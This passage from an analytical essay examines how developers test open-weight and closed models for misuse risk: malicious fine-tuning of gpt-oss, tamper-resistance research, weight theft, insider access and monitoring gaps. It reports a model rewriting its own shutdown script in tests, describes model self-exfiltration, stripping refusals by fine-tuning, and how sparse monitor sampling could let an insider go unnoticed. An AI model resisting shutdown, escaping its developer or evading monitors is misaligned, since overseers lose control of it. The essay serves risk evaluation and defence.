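For a novice, the study is much closer to an upper bound. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of their training data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have, and a novice is also unlikely to have millions of dollars or OpenAI's training methods. Since OpenAI defines High in biology by how much a model helps novices, the test matched the question the company had to answer reasonably well. It would be weaker evidence about a government laboratory with its own specialists and data.

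### Is a small added risk enough?

The result above concerns absolute risk, which is whether the model crosses a danger threshold after an attacker has made it as dangerous as they can. OpenAI also assessed marginal risk, which is how much harm the release would add. In the version of their paper for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, Wallace and colleagues conclude that the "net new harm" from releasing gpt-oss is limited.

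They gave marginal risk more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, reasoning that the company can do little about an open model after release. But one could just as well argue that absolute risk deserves more attention when a release can't be reversed.

To measure marginal risk, the team compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models from China: DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. They trained only gpt-oss for harm and tested the others as released. This makes the conclusion more cautious, because giving the others the same training could only shrink the measured difference. Suppose, with invented scores, that gpt-oss reaches 52 after malicious fine-tuning and the best of the others scores 50 as released, a difference of 2 points. If the same training would lift the other model to 54, gpt-oss adds nothing. If the training would lower its score, attackers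 could still use the original, which scores 50.

The limited training data could have the opposite effect. If a better-equipped attacker could get gpt-oss to 60 and the rival only to 55, the real difference would be 5 points. Nobody can tell from the study which error is larger.

Wallace and colleagues also compared the released gpt-oss, without browsing, with other open models as released. On most of the biology tests, at least one of those models scored at or near the same level. This comparison can't support a claim about what attackers gain, because it leaves out fine-tuning, and two models with the same score before fine-tuning might have different scores after it. A more useful finding, from the model card, is that on most of the tests at least one existing open model came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss without any extra fine-tuning of its own.

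The exception was TroubleshootingBench, where both the released and the retrained gpt-oss did significantly better than the rival models. This was one test out of several, and no model reached the level of a strong expert. But it was the test of hands-on knowledge that isn't available online, so a lead there is harder to dismiss than a lead in textbook biology.

Marginal risk also depends on when it is assessed. OpenAI began by comparing gpt-oss mainly with R1-0528. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during the work and made gpt-oss look less exceptional, although gpt-oss itself had not changed. A developer whose model adds too much risk today could wait for a competitor to release a similar model, then report that its own release adds very little risk.

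Wallace and colleagues recognise a related danger, that a series of open releases could raise capabilities to a dangerous level even if each adds little. Suppose models become dangerous at a score of 60 and the best open model scores 50. Six developers in turn each release a model that scores 2 points higher than the last. Each can truthfully report a small marginal risk, but anybody can then download a model that scores 62, and it stays available because nobody can recall the weights. To prevent this, somebody has to set an absolute limit and apply it to whichever release would cross it.

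Once one developer has ignored the limit, however, holding back the next model protects very few people and gives up the benefits of releasing it openly. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, argued in a July 2026 letter that open models help defenders as well as attackers. CBS News reports that Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, used open-weight models to investigate a break-in to its servers by OpenAI's agents, because the guardrails on leading closed models had misclassified the work as an attack. A misuse test doesn't measure these benefits, so a developer needs to consider them separately, along with both kinds of risk.

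Marginal risk depends on more than scores, because open models may also differ in how easy they are to fine-tune and run, as Wallace and colleagues mention. The smaller gpt-oss model, for instance, works on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. A model that scores no higher than other open models could still add to the risk if it runs on a home computer and the others need a data centre.

### METR's review

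Before OpenAI finished the tests, it asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to criticise its method. METR (2025) later published an account of its part in the review. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the account before publication. METR says it didn't change any conclusions as a result, although it removed a reference to a confidential draft.

The review was narrow. OpenAI would consider only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not judge whether releasing the weights was a good idea, so its involvement shouldn't count as an endorsement of the release.

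METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. METR says OpenAI reported adopting 9 of the 17, but METR's table adds up to 8: five of seven on elicitation, two of six on further tests, one of three requests for other information, and zero of one on mitigations. The difference may come from one urgent recommendation that METR counts as only partly addressed. According to the model card, OpenAI acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations from all reviewers combined, including 9 of the 12 marked as urgent.

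Several of these changes improved the study. An early version of ProtocolQA had overestimated how well models performed, so OpenAI fixed it and reran every model. OpenAI also added the training material on laboratory errors after METR asked for something closer to what the test measures. METR paid special attention to ProtocolQA because o3, which was close to OpenAI's High threshold, had beaten the expert baselines on the other three biology tests, so ProtocolQA alone might decide whether a model counts as High.

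METR could not confirm this, because OpenAI hasn't published the scores at which it would call a model High. OpenAI first told METR that it decides through a holistic process, and later that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology. It didn't share the thresholds, the reasons for them, or how it had registered them. Outsiders can check that the retrained gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but they have to take OpenAI's word that o3 was below the threshold for High.

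OpenAI also turned down a suggestion that would have made the marginal comparison more realistic. A reviewer proposed calculating the combined performance of open and closed models, with the closed models' refusals counted as zero, apparently because an attacker would ask the stronger closed model first and use gpt-oss only for what it refused. OpenAI replied that closed models refused almost none of the harmless stand-in questions, so the calculation wouldn't reveal much about real malicious tasks. That is probably true of these tests, but it means the study didn't measure how useful gpt-oss would be for tasks that closed models refuse.

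The most important exclusion in the review is that OpenAI's threat model didn't cover modified models released by companies with no bad intentions. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively for its own work and then publishes the new weights. The most an attacker can do depends on every version they can get, whoever made it. A novice who could never have trained the start-up's model can download it as easily as the original, and could then score higher with it than with any version OpenAI tested.

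Publishing the start-up's model is a separate decision, and it is reasonable to hold the start-up responsible for testing the model first. But OpenAI's upper bound still doesn't hold, because the start-up may not think of its model as dangerous and may not have the money or specialists to find out. To cover this case, a developer has to assume that some legitimate company will bring more data and expertise to the model than most criminals could.

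### What developers reported in 2026

OpenAI hoped that its method would guide other developers, but a year later few seem to have followed it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (August 2026) describes gpt-oss as the only frontier open-weight model, to its authors' knowledge, for which anyone had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests done before release. If that is right, Meta, Mistral, Moonshot, Xiaomi and DeepSeek had published no such test of a frontier open model by then. Some of them may have run tests privately, and the paper may have missed the newest releases.

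In August 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that runs on a well-equipped home computer. In the model card on Hugging Face's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* page, Meta rates the model's chemical and biological risk as "moderate or lower", based on six published benchmarks and its own tests of the obstacles that real attackers face. The card doesn't include results for a version fine-tuned for harm, though it refers readers to a separate report on Meta's methods.

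The biology argument is partly about marginal risk. Muse Glimmer scored below Kimi K3, a larger open-weight model from Moonshot, on all six benchmarks. The gap was wide on a test of molecular biology (41.5 percent against 58.9) but narrow on ProtocolQA (80.2 against 81.9). (These ProtocolQA scores probably aren't comparable with OpenAI's, since OpenAI rewrote the questions to require written answers.) A gap of less than two points between the models as released gives little assurance about what either could do after further training. The smaller model would presumably also be cheaper to retrain, so an attacker with a modest budget might get further with it.

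For this rating, Meta inferred Muse Glimmer's cyber risk from that of Muse Spark 1.0 instead of measuring it. Muse Spark is a closed model that had been rated "moderate or lower", and Muse Glimmer is broadly weaker. Meta says it evaluated Muse Spark both before and after applying protections, so the rating needn't depend on the safeguards around the service. But anyone can retrain Muse Glimmer, which no customer can freely do with Muse Spark, and enough training might make a weaker model better than a stronger one in a narrow field. Meta would need some reason to think that fine-tuning couldn't do this for Muse Glimmer's cyber skills. The gpt-oss results offer a little support, since training barely improved that model's hacking, but they come from a different model that is a year older.

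The most detailed cyber tests of Kimi K3 came from two government institutes, UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They tested the model while Moonshot was offering it only as a service and published their findings a few days before the planned release of the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from developing exploits or attacking simulated networks. The institutes compared Kimi K3 with closed American models running without their system-level safeguards. They do not mention testing a fine-tuned Kimi K3.

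Anti-refusal fine-tuning would probably have added little to these scores, for the same reason as with gpt-oss. Training the model to be better at hacking might have added more. As tested, Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on a set of 41 exploit-development tasks and never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The best models reached that outcome on 20 of the 41 tasks on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, and the leading American models got to step 28.5.

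Kimi K3's results are more worrying when compared with those of other open models. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model for hacking as of June, had scored 24 percent on the exploit tasks and reached step 11 of the network attack. Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders. The institutes had previously seen only closed models do this. A few more releases with gains of this size would bring open models to where the best closed ones were in July, and attackers using them would not have to get past a provider's filters.

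DeepSeek published a new policy on 3 December 2026 that treats hosting a model and releasing its weights as separate decisions. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) explains that approval for the hosted service will no longer carry over to the weights. This fits the rule of matching the test to the attacker's access. DeepSeek will compare each candidate with the strongest model already available to download and with leading closed models available through an API. If it relies on those comparisons alone, small steps from one release to the next could add up, as Wallace and colleagues describe. And if it compares the models only as released, it will learn little about what attackers could turn them into.

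The same distinction applies to a model's own conduct. About a week before the policy appeared, the outside evaluator Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model had tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 percent of tests without the provider's guardrails and 12 percent with its filters active. The 40 percent figure is more relevant to someone who downloads the weights, though both rates could differ in other situations or after further training.

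Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) proposes releasing models in stages and choosing, at each stage, the most open option that the evidence supports. The company, which has published an open-weight model called Inkling, also wants developers to consider whether defenders are ready for a release. Staging gives testers some time before the weights are out, but Kimi K3's hosted stage was due to last only 11 days. The two institutes had time to run a selection of their tests, but 11 days would have left very little time to collect specialist data and retrain a frontier model.

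The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published in November 2026, calls testing under adversarial fine-tuning necessary before an open release. Developers who accept this would still have to agree on what such a test involves. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that even a standard fine-tuning attack can vary in training method, settings and number of steps. Two developers could therefore both report that their models had passed, even if one ran the attack for an afternoon and the other for a month.

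## How much fine-tuning effort to assume

A developer that tests its model under fine-tuning has to assume how capable the person doing the fine-tuning is. Anyone from a teenager with a gaming computer to a company with its own biologists can download the same open weights, and a test based on one may give a badly wrong estimate of what the other could do.

### Three kinds of attacker

The least skilled attacker does no training and runs an "uncensored" model that someone else has published. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, there are thousands of these. To cover this case, testers need a version of the model with refusals removed, along with ordinary prompts and tools. Because they are testing before the release, they have to make this version themselves, and it has to be at least as good as any that other people are likely to publish.

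A skilled amateur can fine-tune a model but has little money and no specialist colleagues. Removing refusals has been within this person's means for years. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, now an old model, for less than $200 in computing costs. The amateur can also train a model on freely available material about a dangerous field. The matching test therefore uses a model that has had anti-refusal fine-tuning, followed by a modest amount of capability fine-tuning on public data.

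A funded team can pay for specialist data, long training runs and experts. OpenAI's attacker with a seven-figure budget is an example. Full malicious fine-tuning is the right test for such a team, but the result is an upper bound on what the team could achieve only if it is no better than the testers.

The table applies this to the earlier invented example, in which a score of 60 indicates danger. The amateur's score is a new invention.

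| Attacker | What the attacker contributes | Version to test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloader | Nothing beyond prompts and tools | Refusals removed | 55 |
| Skilled amateur | Training skill, public data | Refusals removed, then modest capability fine-tuning | 58 |
| Funded team | Specialists, their data, a large budget | Full malicious fine-tuning | 70 |

The model would be safe with the first two attackers but not with the third. A developer that publishes weights can't choose who downloads them, so it has to consider all three.

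The downloader's ceiling would also rise immediately from 55 to 70 if a well-funded company published its retrained model. METR found that OpenAI's study left out this case.

### Whether to assume the strongest

The best reason to assume a funded team is that people can still use the weights long after the test. Methods improve and get cheaper, and work that needs a specialist this year may need only free software in two years. A budget that is realistic for an amateur today could be far too low for one who downloads the same weights in 2028. Small changes can also improve a model more than testers expect. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that fairly simple modifications can raise a model's performance well above what its developer advertises, and that nobody understands this untapped capability well in open-weight models. Extensive fine-tuning before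 release gives testers a better chance of finding it. If the model still stays below the danger threshold, the developer doesn't have to argue about who its attackers are.

A failure is hard to interpret because some of a fine-tuned model's skill comes from its trainers. Suppose virologists spend six months writing expert answers about failed experiments, and a model trained on those answers scores 70. Some of the 15-point gain over the helpful-only version reflects knowledge the virologists already had. A group that can write such answers has less need for a model that provides them. Wallace and colleagues noted that a novice probably couldn't assemble some of their training data. If the developer treats 70 as a measure of how much the model helps attackers, it overstates that help by including knowledge the attackers would have to supply themselves.

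The 70 still matters, because one expert could use a model to pass knowledge on to many people who lack it, and a team with good data on one part of a project may need the model's help with the rest.

Testers could roughly estimate the model's own contribution by giving the same training to an older open-weight model. If the older model rises from 40 to 68, most of the danger comes from the training data, and withholding the new model would lower the attackers' score by only 2 points. If it rises only to 45, the new model contributes a great deal. This control would roughly double the cost of the training, but it would address the most obvious objection to the result.

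The expertise the data requires also depends on the field. In hacking, a program can often check whether an attack on a practice system has worked, so a model can learn by trial and error without an expert to mark its answers. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on hacking puzzles this way. In biology, somebody has to know the right answer or do the experiment. So assuming that attackers lack good training data is safer for biological weapons than for cyberattacks.

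Reporting a score for each kind of attacker would let readers apply their own view of how common funded teams are.

### When there is nothing to unlock

If the developer filtered the dangerous material out of the training data, the model may have little dangerous knowledge, so it would score low even after fine-tuning removed its refusals. That low score wouldn't show that the model is safe to publish, because an attacker could train it on the missing material. Testers therefore have to find out how much retraining would restore the knowledge.

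O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, measured this for hazardous biology. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and on about 550 billion tokens of text. One model was trained on unfiltered data. For the others, the researchers flagged every document that contained two or more terms from a blocklist, such as "pathogen". Their stricter filter removed all flagged documents, which made up 8.42 percent of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder filter used a small classifier in the final stage of training to recheck the flagged documents and restore some of them. The filtering took less than 1 percent as much computation as the training.

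O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test on subjects related to biological weapons, with questions that are harmless in themselves. The test is easy to game, since always picking the longest answer gets 46 percent right, compared with 25 percent for blind guessing. The researchers therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance, though their general knowledge had not noticeably suffered.

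The team then tried to restore the filtered knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 24,453 documents about hazardous biology, the same collection they had used to draw up the blocklist. Two passes through the collection took about 10,000 steps (updates to the weights) and 305 million tokens. At the end, the filtered models still showed substantial resistance to relearning the material. The safeguards that the team had added after training failed after less than a tenth as much fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid those safeguards but restored none of the filtered knowledge.

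In absolute terms, this is not much retraining. The 305 million tokens are about one part in 1,800 of the original training text. The work took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, or roughly $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour for each. O'Brien and colleagues also consider this a small amount, because anybody who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run a few thousand more. They expect good data to be harder to get. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to produce, and dangerous material might take more expertise to assemble than this harmless substitute. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, which has some of the same authors, however, calls it unclear how far the need for data would hold attackers back.

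A developer that filters its own training data can keep the documents it removed and retrain the model on them. This would test the model more strictly than most attackers could. Wallace and colleagues didn't do this with gpt-oss. It might not have changed much, because *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites their work as an example of filtering that proved ineffective. Testers therefore can't assume that a model lacks the relevant knowledge just because its developer says it filtered the data. According to O'Brien and colleagues, the leading developers that mentioned such filtering didn't say precisely what they had removed or how they had checked the result.

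Filtering also does little to stop a model from using information that somebody puts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When the abstract was in the prompt, the filtered models did well. Adding one of the later safeguards to a filtered model largely prevented this, but no model withstood the combination of fine-tuning and supplied text. A test of a filtered model should therefore include a search tool and relevant documents. (An attacker who can find the right paper could also read it without a model, so the added danger may be small. Whether an ignorant model with a search tool is as useful as a knowledgeable one on a long, difficult task is still an open question.)

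The experiment used small, text-only models that were weaker than other models of their size, and it tested knowledge rather than the ability to carry out a project. A much larger model might work out some of the missing material from related, harmless science. Until somebody repeats the experiment at that scale, the 10,000-step allowance applies only to the models tested.

### Refusals that are meant to survive retraining

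Other researchers try to make a model's refusals hard to train away. One approach simulates attacks during safety training and rewards the model for still refusing afterwards. If this worked reliably, an amateur's training run might fail, and testers could reasonably assess the threat from amateurs using a version with more of its safeguards intact.

Researchers who propose a defence often report that it survives thousands or even tens of thousands of training examples. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that when other people run the attack, the best defences so far last only several hundred steps. This is partly because a defence can hold against one set of training settings and fail against a slightly different one.

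Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, therefore searched for the settings that worked best. They tried nine kinds of tampering on each of 21 open-weight models, including five hardened versions of Llama 3 8B, with 40 trials for each pairing of model and tampering method. They counted a result only if the altered model kept at least 90 percent of its score on a test of general knowledge. This excluded, for example, one Qwen model that became compliant but whose score fell from 59 to 18 percent.

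At least one attack succeeded against every model. All of them ended above 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, which rewards specific and convincing answers as well as compliance. The most resistant hardened model lowered the worst result by 0.12, but it was too weak for ordinary work even before any attack, scoring only about 18 percent on the general test, compared with about 45 percent for the original.

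Some defences did help against a much weaker attack that used few training steps and mostly harmless data. After the researchers adjusted one defence for this attack, it cut the harmfulness score of an 8-billion-parameter model from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, none of the adjusted defences brought the score below 0.82. The weak attack may resemble fine-tuning by a business that damages a model's refusals by accident, but it isn't a good stand-in for fine-tuning by a skilled amateur, who can keep training for a few more hours at very little cost.

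Most of the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, but the researchers also ran preliminary tests on models with 32 and 70 billion, which were about as easy to alter. They didn't study models with filtered training data.

A test that includes only fine-tuning may also be too narrow. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that defences built to withstand fine-tuning could fail against simpler attacks that involve no fine-tuning.

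### Releases with a protected part

A developer could also publish most of a model and keep a small part of it fixed. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Immunity*, propose such a fixed component. During training, each example sends a signal back through the model's layers that determines how their weights change. The component blocks this signal for examples that resemble known harmful ones, so the layers before it learn little from them, while harmless training mostly continues. In the researchers' tests, harmful fine-tuning left the model about as resistant to attack as it was before release, although on one dataset the component also interfered with more of the safe examples.

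The result depends heavily on the attacker the researchers assume, who has one graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory and about 100 harmful examples. More importantly, they exclude anyone who deletes, bypasses, replaces or retrains the protected part. They argue that these attacks require much greater resources than ordinary fine-tuning, and that an attacker with far greater resources could train a separate harmful model instead.

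Many attackers fall between those two. Somebody with ten processors, or a few thousand examples, is well outside what the tests covered but still far from able to train a frontier model. The skilled amateur might be in this group, and a funded team almost certainly would be. Huang and colleagues don't claim to have a finished product or to cover more general attacks. A developer that relied on a design like theirs would also have to test the attacks they excluded, by giving capable people the released files and letting them tamper with the protected part. Otherwise its upper bound would apply only to attackers who leave that part alone.

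### Fine-tuning services for closed models

Customers can fine-tune some closed models through fine-tuning services, so evaluators cannot assume heavy fine-tuning for open models and none for closed ones. Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) found in *Jailbreak-Tuning* that the services for models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could be used to produce helpful-only versions. They advise developers to assume, when testing any model that customers can fine-tune, that all its safeguards will fail.

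The starting rule for this case, testing through the customer's own channel, has the same weakness as a red team's attack on a guarded service. A helpful-only version gives a better bound, but it doesn't cover a customer who also teaches the model something. Testers should therefore add capability fine-tuning within the service's limits, such as the number of examples it accepts. They can do this with the screening off, so the result doesn't depend on how good the screening is.

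OpenAI has since begun to close its fine-tuning service. It stopped accepting new customers on 7 May 2026, and on 2 July it cut off organisations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will lose the ability to start new training jobs on 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. It will retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, both of which Murphy and colleagues tested, on 14 January 2027.

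OpenAI's notice gives no reason for the closure, so it would be wrong to count the closure as a safety measure. The notice also covers only the self-serve platform, so large customers may still be able to make private arrangements. The newest models may never have been available on the platform. A developer in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* says that customers could fine-tune only versions of GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, although the International AI Safety Report gives GPT-5 as an example.

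### Does restricting open weights miss the target?

The weakness in these services has become part of an argument against restricting open models. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. The main argument for restricting open weights is that attackers can fine-tune the safeguards away.
2. Researchers have done the same to closed models through the developers' own services.
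3. A restriction on publishing weights therefore deals with only one route to a stripped model and leaves the underlying weakness in place.

Gomes adds that European rules have a similar gap. They presume that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 calculations, and they give new duties only to people who modify a model significantly. Removing refusals takes too little computation to count as significant. He also expects restrictions to push people towards smuggled chips, foreign providers and private copies, where nobody can see what they are doing. He proposes verifiable controls in the chips that run the models, along with software safeguards, legal liability and an international body, instead of restrictions on the weights.

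The second step is well supported, and Murphy and colleagues' finding supports it more strongly than the older experiments Gomes cites. The conclusion is less convincing, because the two routes leave a developer with very different options. A provider that hosts the fine-tuning can screen the training examples, record who sent them and filter the retrained model's output. If a new trick gets past the screening, the provider can check old uploads for it and shut down the models involved. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* accepts that the problem isn't exclusive to open weights, but says it is far cheaper to cause there and can't be reversed.

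*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* gives an example of the difference. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outsiders found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

Withdrawal can't take back an answer that an attacker has already received, and it happens only if the provider notices the misuse. The advantage of a closed service depends on how well the provider monitors it. An unscreened service with poor records would have little advantage over published weights until somebody shut it down. The eight months' notice that OpenAI gave its last fine-tuning customers would be much too slow in an emergency, though OpenAI says it can retire models faster when safety requires it.

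Gomes's point about displacement still holds despite this reply. A company that can no longer fine-tune OpenAI's models may download an open-weight model and train that instead, and then no provider will see its training examples.

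## Stolen weights and insiders: the case for full removal

A developer that keeps its weights private may still lose them. If somebody steals a copy, the effect is much like an open release, except that the developer did not choose it and may not know about it. The argument for testing a fully stripped model in this case has four steps:

1. A thief runs the model on their own machines, so filters, monitoring and account bans no longer apply.
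2. The only safeguards left are inside the weights, and the thief can train those away.
3. Anybody able to steal the weights probably has the skill to do that training.
4. So the most a thief can get is the score of a model without refusals and with extra training for harm.

Step 1 is nearly true by definition, as long as the thief gets a file that works. Encryption can prevent that, because a thief who copies an encrypted file without its key can't run the model. The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, calls for encrypting stored weights and decrypting them only into temporary memory. A thief with a working copy still needs enough hardware to run a very large model and may have to rent it. The company renting out the chips could investigate a suspicious customer, but it wouldn't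 normally filter the model's answers.

Step 2 is well supported for refusals, since Hossain and colleagues got past them in all 21 open-weight models they attacked. It is less certain for gaps left by data filtering, because O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models still resisted retraining after 10,000 steps. But a thief may have an advantage over somebody who downloads open weights. If the developer kept the documents it filtered out, they may be on the same network as the model, where the thief could take them too.

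Step 3 is the weakest because breaking into a network and retraining a model are different skills, and neither involves virology. Removing refusals takes so few resources that testers should assume any thief can do it, but teaching the model more about pathogens takes data and expertise that a team of hackers may lack.

However, the thief need not be the one who uses the model. A criminal group could sell the file to someone with the right specialists, or post it online, where every kind of fine-tuning attacker could get it. A thief might also steal the developer's unpublished training methods. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, from the American research organisation RAND, identifies 44 ways such knowledge could leak, and notes that a brief conversation is enough to pass on some of it.

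Step 4 therefore holds best for a government, or for a thief who sells or publishes the weights. A small group that keeps the weights to itself probably couldn't do as well. But the developer can't know which it will face, so it has good reason to use the 70 in the earlier invented example rather than the helpful-only 55. Even the 70 may be too low for a government with its own weapons specialists, whose data could be better than the testers'.

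### Who the thief is

Developers who sign the Code must state which attackers their security should stop, including insiders and outside groups that don't work for a state. The Code describes an attack by such a group as roughly the work of ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to EUR 1 million on it. They start with extensive infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the developer.

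This definition covers the theft but not what happens afterwards. OpenAI assumed a similar sum in its gpt-oss study, but for computing alone. The attackers described in the Code might have little left for training after paying for the break-in, unless they found a buyer for the weights.

RAND's scale covers a wider range of attackers, from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced nation states. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues (2024) developed it in the RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights*. They identified 38 distinct ways to attack and estimated which attackers could carry out each one, according to a summary of the same title from Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

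The report also defines five security levels. According to *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, a developer at level 1 can withstand amateurs, and one at level 3 can withstand crime syndicates or insiders. Level 5 is for a developer that a state has made a priority target. The Code's ten professionals are probably near the middle of this scale.

Reaching the highest security level would require major changes to how developers run their models. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes purpose-built facilities in which some connections can physically carry data in only one direction. It acknowledges constraints such as limited connectivity and fixed software. These would be awkward for a company that serves customers over the internet and updates its products often.

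*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of Anthropic's report, says that Anthropic designed its current protections to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. They are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders, or states that can chain together previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic says that no frontier developer, itself included, can currently withstand such attackers.

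The company's protections include requiring two people to approve access to weights and limiting how fast data can leave its systems. The speed limit helps because the files are large. If a model took up 1 terabyte and a thief could send out only 10 megabits a second, copying it would take about nine days, which gives the company time to notice. These protections make theft less likely to succeed, but they don't change what the model can do for a thief who succeeds.

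### Which files there are to steal

A thief's ceiling depends on everything the developer has stored, including any helpful-only version kept for research.

The safeguards on the public product may be entirely separate from the model's weights. Like their 5.1 successors, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Mythos 5 runs without Fable 5's classifiers for high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, and only vetted partners get access to it. But anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would also have Mythos 5.

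The developer may also have a stronger model that it never plans to release. Anthropic's August risk report disclosed one, called Model 2, that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Model 2 has not been through the company's full set of pre-deployment tests. Less testing may be reasonable for a model that no customer will use, but a thief could take it as easily as a released one, so an upper bound on the risk from theft needs to cover the most capable model in storage.

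Attackers can also copy some of a model's abilities without taking any files, by collecting its answers and training another model on them (distillation). According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic counts an attack as successful if it gathers roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and makes the other model better at tasks such as hacking or biology. To measure its defences, the company trained base models on transcripts from its own service. These newly trained models are the right version to test, because an attacker would end up with a model like them rather than with Claude. The defences, which include paraphrasing the text Claude writes between tool calls, clearly reduced the gains in coding and hacking, but the results in biology were mixed.

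### Insiders who take nothing

An employee who is allowed to use a helpful-only model for research can ask it about pathogens without copying the weights. A helpful-only test with strong prompts and tools is enough for an insider who cannot change the model. If the insider's job includes starting training runs, the developer should add capability fine-tuning to the test, since the insider could use the company's own tools and computers until someone noticed.

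Many insiders are contractors rather than employees. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate them. Roughly 50,000 people had this access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors vetted them, and Anthropic says many of these vendors couldn't have screened out even an attacker with only basic technical training. It also says a would-be attacker could probably have got a job as a red-teamer at one of these vendors.

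The setting that switched off the classifiers also switched off the logging of suspicious requests, so Anthropic had to search the old transcripts with another model. That model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, but all except 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The search would have missed any misuse that the model didn't recognise as harmful, though Anthropic points out that most of the conversations were short, and serious help with a weapon would take a much longer one.

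The models these contractors used lacked one safeguard, the external filter, but the report doesn't suggest that all of the contractors had helpful-only models. Testing with the filter off would match the access they had, and testing a helpful-only model would account for jailbreaks.

In a separate incident, a few contractors used a flaw in one of these platforms to get an API key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the key gave them access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological classifiers. Anthropic closed the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took any weights. A developer that considers only stolen weights would miss this case, even though the contractors faced fewer safeguards than an ordinary customer does.

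Some outsiders have such access with the developer's permission. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it has asked every organisation testing pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of best practices. It is also building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

Monitoring may not catch a careful insider. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's automated monitors cover some kinds of internal agent traffic fully, but sample only 0.2 percent of other internal traffic that involves tools. If the sampling is random, an insider could send about 350 such requests before there was an even chance that a monitor had read one, and the monitor would still have to recognise it as harmful. The developer shouldn't lower an insider's score on the assumption that monitoring will interrupt the work.

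### When the insider is the model

The Code counts AI models among the possible insider threats. Its definition includes "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out of secure storage. It calls for developers to run models in sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what the models' code can reach.

As with other kinds of misconduct, evaluators need a version without refusals to test whether a model could copy itself out of the developer's systems, and the version the developer runs to test whether it would try.

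An escaped copy of the model would still refuse harmful requests, because escaping doesn't retrain it. Full removal of safeguards becomes relevant if someone then finds the copy, or if the model can arrange its own retraining.

Anthropic lists self-exfiltration among eight ways a misaligned model might cause a catastrophe, and argues that the company would probably notice an escape and limit the damage. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, is not convinced that Anthropic could reliably stop future models from escaping.

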